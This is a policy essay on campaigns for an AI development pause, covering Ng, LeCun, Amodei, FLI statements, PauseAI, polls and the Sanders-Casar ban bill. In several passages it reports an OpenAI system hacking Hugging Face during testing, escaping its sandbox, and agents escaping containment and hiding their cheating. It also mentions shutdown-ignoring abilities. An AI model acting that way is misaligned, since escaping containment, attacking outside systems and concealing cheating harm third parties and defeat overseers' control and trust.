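Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the proposed moratorium "a terrible idea", Fortune reported. He and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained their objections in a conversation that April, recorded in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Both acknowledged problems with AI, listing bias, toxic output, false answers and the power of a few companies. LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products as they do drugs, cars and aircraft, but he saw no point in regulating research, because it produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, which he blamed for the empire's decline from a leader in mathematics and science to an intellectual backwater.

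Ng added that better models would help people in education and health care, so a pause would also do harm. He thought companies would not stop voluntarily, and that it would be even worse for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. He also rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, because a virus could have escaped from a laboratory, whereas he thought an AI escaping human control was implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. LeCun considered it too early to design safety measures for human-level AI, and compared it to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist.

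This is a serious objection to the demand, and much of it would hold even if everyone agreed on the dangers. It is also close to Marcus's own proposal of February 2023, which would have left research alone. LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, and that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm. He and Marcus differed over who has to produce the evidence, since Marcus wanted proof of safety before wide release and LeCun wanted proof of harm before anyone withdrew the product.

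The weak point is the line between products and research. OpenAI's system hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before its release, so a rule that covers only products would have applied too late. Ng's confidence about escape also looks doubtful now, since The Next Web described the same system as breaking out of its sandbox. The incident fell far short of outwitting billions of people, but it did cause harm outside the laboratory, and the risk of such harm is what made Asilomar relevant to viruses.

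Both men still oppose slowing down and have become more suspicious of the people who want it. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude, LeCun told Senator Chris Murphy on X that people seeking regulatory capture were playing him. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. He was about to leave Meta to start his own AI company.

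In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn it against AI. A British group found that messages about extinction mostly failed, those about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng wants to limit harmful applications, and he supported a White House proposal to stop states from restricting AI development.

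Ng's complaint doesn't apply to Marcus, who campaigns on the harms he expects. It does apply to someone who fears extinction and cares little about data centres' water use, but campaigns on water because the issue polls well. People can honestly campaign on whichever of their real reasons is most persuasive, but not on one they've invented.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this suspicion its best-known form in 1983, in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support it because they want people to drink less. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because the legal shops will be closed. Even if the two groups never meet, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers profit from it.

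But they want different versions of the law. A Baptist would like the police to stop all Sunday sales, but a bootlegger wants them to close the shops and leave illegal sellers alone. Similarly, when the US wrote its clean air rules of 1977, environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air and eastern mining interests wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The resulting rules in effect made new power plants install scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal, which took away much of the western mines' advantage.

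Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which were supposed to curb the big banks but left them bigger. But he accepted that it isn't enough to question people's motives without answering their arguments. He has a financial interest too, since he invests in AI start-ups and rules that burden them would hurt his investments.

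Elon Musk is the most obvious of the 2023 signatories to suspect of self-interest. His AI company, xAI, was registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and he announced it publicly in July. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, complained that a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while other companies caught up. That would have suited xAI, which had no model yet and could have trained one up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause.

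Tegmark found the accusation "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. But PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the 2021 gift to FLI from Musk's foundation at about €3.5 million, the largest from any listed donor. Musk had already given FLI $10 million in 2015, eight years before xAI existed, so he did not invent his concern about AI to help the company. The dates show that he stood to gain from the pause, but not that he signed for that reason.

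Changing the threshold would not have removed the problem, because a high threshold lets the followers catch up with the leader and a low one preserves the leader's advantage. Any pause will help some company, so showing that a company benefits is not enough to discredit the pause.

### The chief executives ask to slow down

By September 2026 the people Andreessen had cast as bootleggers were asking for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned on 12 September that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that all the leading companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that the US government consider antitrust waivers so companies could coordinate on safety, and that democracies seek an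 understanding with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Musk, whose SpaceX now includes a large AI business, wrote that "Dario is right".

Critics had already accused Amodei of wanting to regulate his competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* attacked his proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent tests. It likened this to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", and that everything depends on what the regulation contains.

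He is right about that, and his own proposals differ in this respect. Evaluators with desks and laptops at the leading companies would mostly burden those companies. A power to block models could also keep out open-source developers. Safety is a reason to be strict with them, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but Anthropic would still gain from having fewer free competitors.

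On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Competitors who agree to hold back better products are doing what a cartel does, even if they sincerely fear those products. But saying in public that everyone should slow down differs from agreeing to do it, and the lawsuit depends on that difference. If a government ordered the pause, companies would not need a private agreement, but they would have strong reasons to lobby over the terms.

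Amodei's interests don't make him wrong, but they matter more for claims outsiders have to take on trust, such as his forecast of a swarm within a year, than for those they can check, such as the attack on Hugging Face. This is a good argument for his evaluators, provided the companies don't choose them. The other side has interests too. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quoted the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, as urging developers to "run as fast as you can". Ignoring everyone with money at stake would leave few experts to listen to on either side.

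Motives are a better guide to what will happen once lawmakers start drafting. Companies know more about their systems than legislators do, and they can afford to argue over every clause. Marcus told McCarty Carino that regulation would work only if governments and technology companies agreed to work together, an arrangement that gives the companies a say from the start. If Marcus wants a pause that serves his purposes rather than the companies', he needs to settle the threshold and the condition for ending the pause before they do.

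## What later coalitions show

The Future of Life Institute's next big open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, did set conditions for ending the ban it sought. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable and "strong public buy-in". Its short preamble lists concerns, starting with economic obsolescence and ending with "potential human extinction".

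Someone who fears losing control of AI will care most about the first condition, the scientists' verdict. Someone who fears for jobs or human dignity will care more about the second, because it lets the public refuse a machine that scientists consider safe. The Statement also doesn't guarantee that the ban will end once both conditions are met, so even someone who never wants superintelligence can sign.

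### Who signed in 2025, and why

FLI sought politically diverse signatories. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck were on the list because FLI wanted to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

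Hardin (2026) collected some of the signatories' reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Stuart Russell said the Statement simply demanded adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause extinction, and was not a ban in the usual sense. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies" to sell advertising.

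Good evidence of safety would satisfy Russell, but it might not satisfy Moore if he thinks the act itself is wrong. Gordon-Levitt mostly objects to products that companies already sell. He said these products were what the companies really mean by superintelligence, but a ban on superintelligence as the Statement defines it would not affect today's chatbots.

Marcus is not among the signatories named in the launch release or in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Both name only a few dozen people, so he may still have signed. Signing would not have contradicted his opposition to a permanent ban, because this one was conditional.

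Readers disagreed about what the Statement would stop. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, took it to mean that, under present conditions, nobody should build anything that might plausibly be superintelligence. He did not see it as a call to pause now, and noted that its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. One critic, the policy analyst Dean Ball, said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "never". He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he couldn't see how existing research could continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Statement, because he had assumed the drafters included that condition to win over people like Ball.

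Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of signing a vague demand. But legislators eventually had to define both words, and Ball pointed out that child labour is much easier to regulate.

### From shared principles to a shared stage

In January 2026 FLI brought together a still wider group in New Orleans to write principles for what it calls the pro-human movement. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations among those that issued the principles on 4 March. The resulting document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), rejects a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs. Its signatories include Bengio, Bannon, Rice, more than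 900 other people and 313 organisations. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, also signed.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. Sunstein advised people who disagree about abstractions to settle on something particular, but these themes are themselves abstract. A union and a Microsoft executive can both want humans in charge without agreeing to halt anything, which helps explain how the list grew so broad.

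Several hundred people attended FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. They included religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The headliners were Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Bannon, who had worked in Trump's first White House.

Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of technology companies. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon thought Congress would take too long to slow AI down and wanted executive action instead. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) quoted Bannon as wanting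 to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He would give China no chips or American technology.

This disagreement affects the pause. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had just said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Sanders's answer is to get China to stop too, and Bannon's is to make sure that China can't catch up. A treaty needs China's consent, which is harder to get while the United States is cutting off its access to technology. Sanders and Bannon could still agree on controlling chip exports, and the bill Sanders introduced the following week lists export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad. But Sanders could offer to relax the controls in return for a verified Chinese pause, which Bannon probably wouldn't do.

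### PauseAI's single demand

PauseAI tries to avoid this problem by sticking to one demand. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in 2023 out of fear of extinction. Its *Theory of Change* calls on the world to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to do it "safely and under democratic control". Frontier AI means the most capable systems. PauseAI's advocates argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". They also want an organised body of supporters who would be useful for any serious safety policy, even if no pause comes.

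PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells campaigners to support no party, to have no opinions on anything except AI, and never to hide how worried they are in order to seem credible. Someone who joins because of job losses therefore knows that the organisers fear something worse. This partly answers Ng's complaint about campaigners who choose whichever message polls best.

In February 2026, PauseAI's British branch organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms. The rough aim was to bring both camps together, and it worked better than in 2023. About 300 people, split equally between the two groups, marched past the offices of OpenAI and other companies, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The branch called the march a great success of coalition building, but the success was small, and people can march together without agreeing on when AI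 development should restart.

Some people in the AI safety camp like this strategy because other people's worries can multiply support for shared policies, while others fear that mixing different complaints will backfire. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* described an attempt to unite neo-Luddites, AI ethicists, environmentalists and copyright lobbyists, and objected that such a coalition could hardly choose among the very many possible AI policies without a better grasp of political strategy. PauseAI's advocates take the risk of drift seriously, and say they designed the movement's structure to stop it from polarising or turning against AI in general.

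Having one demand helps a coalition, because an ally who wants something else can campaign for it elsewhere. But it doesn't settle what "democratic control" means. Someone who fears extinction might be satisfied with a treaty ratified by elected governments, while a trade unionist might want workers to have a veto.

### What the polls asked

FLI published a US poll together with the 2025 Statement. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo, and 73% wanted robust regulation. According to the launch release, 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The next day, Colbourn (2025) posted a fuller summary in *Statement on Superintelligence*. It shows that the 64% combines supporters of a conditional ban, who wanted to wait for proof of safety, with supporters of a permanent ban, who thought superhuman AI should never be developed.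 Marcus and Sanders would later disagree over this distinction.

The wording also matters for the 5%. The summary describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development", which doesn't sound attractive even to many people who like AI. Tegmark then said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who didn't endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race, though some were probably undecided. On strong regulation, 73% were for and 12% against, leaving 15% who were neither.

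The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February to choose between opposing statements. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Reportedly 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. The five-point increase from 2025 doesn't show that support rose, because the format was different, and a choice between two statements can push people with weak opinions onto one side.

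None of these figures measures support for a temporary pause on training or shows why people answered as they did. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites another poll, by the Associated Press and two University of Chicago centres, that measured a possible reason for supporting a policy but not support for the policy itself. In that poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. These polls don't show how many supporters of a superintelligence ban are mainly thinking about electricity and water.

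### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is AGI, so the permanent ban covers more than its name suggests. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the bill text as having a narrower definition, a system that beats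 people in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because AI already matches people at quite a broad range of tasks.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

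This exit condition is clearer than the one in the 2023 letter, but it is administrative, so the pause could end or continue without anyone learning whether the systems were safe. A president who disliked the pause could end it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, and a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause for years.

The sponsors offer several reasons for the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes him as saying that companies are losing control of their technology and that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he worried about a Chernobyl-scale disaster and damage to democracy and the financial system. Some supporters inside AI companies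 went further. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not united people who worry about superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted something "more measured".

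### Why Marcus opposed it

Marcus opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it, before he could read the full text. He was content with Sanders's tweet calling for an immediate global pause, and he wanted an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. But he thought a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and had focused on hypothetical risks and neglected current ones.

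His strongest objection is to the ban's permanence. A person who wants reliable AI has no reason to forbid it forever, however capable it becomes. He is also right that the ban is unilateral. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop even if no agreement were reached. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had raised the same objection.

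The charge about hypothetical risks is less convincing. It fits the clause about disempowering humanity, but Sanders also cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment in that attack and tried to hide their cheating. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or making unauthorised cyberattacks. Still, like any halt to training, the bill would do little about models already in use.

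Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director. Aguirre would let companies keep developing narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build more capable systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. He liked that this sets a high bar and gives companies an incentive to meet it, whereas only Congress could undo the Sanders-Casar ban.

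This comes closer to a usable exit condition because it specifies who must produce the evidence and who judges it. But somebody still has to decide how much assurance counts as high. If no developer can ever provide it, Aguirre's wording amounts to a permanent ban, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could strictly prove a superintelligence safe. Aguirre's exemption would also leave weaker but unreliable AI on the market, which was Marcus's main worry in 2023. He accepts this because he would regulate the more immediate risks separately.

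### Different reasons imply different pauses

Aguirre's condition also does not cover jobs or who owns the machines. The table shows what each of four common reasons for a pause would require if it were a person's only reason.

| Reason | What should stop | For how long | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Wide release of untrustworthy systems, and their access to the internet; training too, if better models would do more harm | Until the faults are fixed, perhaps years | Independent tests show that a system is reliable enough for its intended use |
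| Extinction | Training of more capable systems everywhere, even for use inside a lab | Indefinitely, perhaps decades | Developers can show that they control systems smarter than people |
| Jobs | Use of AI to replace workers, or construction of the data centres it needs | Until protections are in force | Laws secure workers' jobs or incomes |
| Concentrated power | Perhaps nothing, since a halt could protect the leading companies | No obvious length | The public gains real control over the companies, or a share in them |

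Sanders's other bills fit the last two rows quite well. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, would stop construction until Congress protects the public from AI. Before construction could resume, Congress would have to require safety reviews, worker and environmental protections, and the consent of local communities, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. To address concentrated power, Sanders proposed giving the public a half stake in the largest AI companies, which wouldn't require them to stop anything (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

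If independent evaluators certified a powerful new model as reliable and under control, Marcus could agree to end the pause, and so could many people who fear extinction. Someone who fears for jobs would have more reason to keep the pause, because a reliable machine can replace more workers than an unreliable one. A coalition could prevent this split by requiring that every member's condition be met before the pause ends, but then any one group could prolong the pause long after the others wanted it to end.

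One person can face the same conflict. If Sanders got both his wealth fund and his September bill, the public would own half of the companies that had to stop under the bill, and would lose money until they started again.
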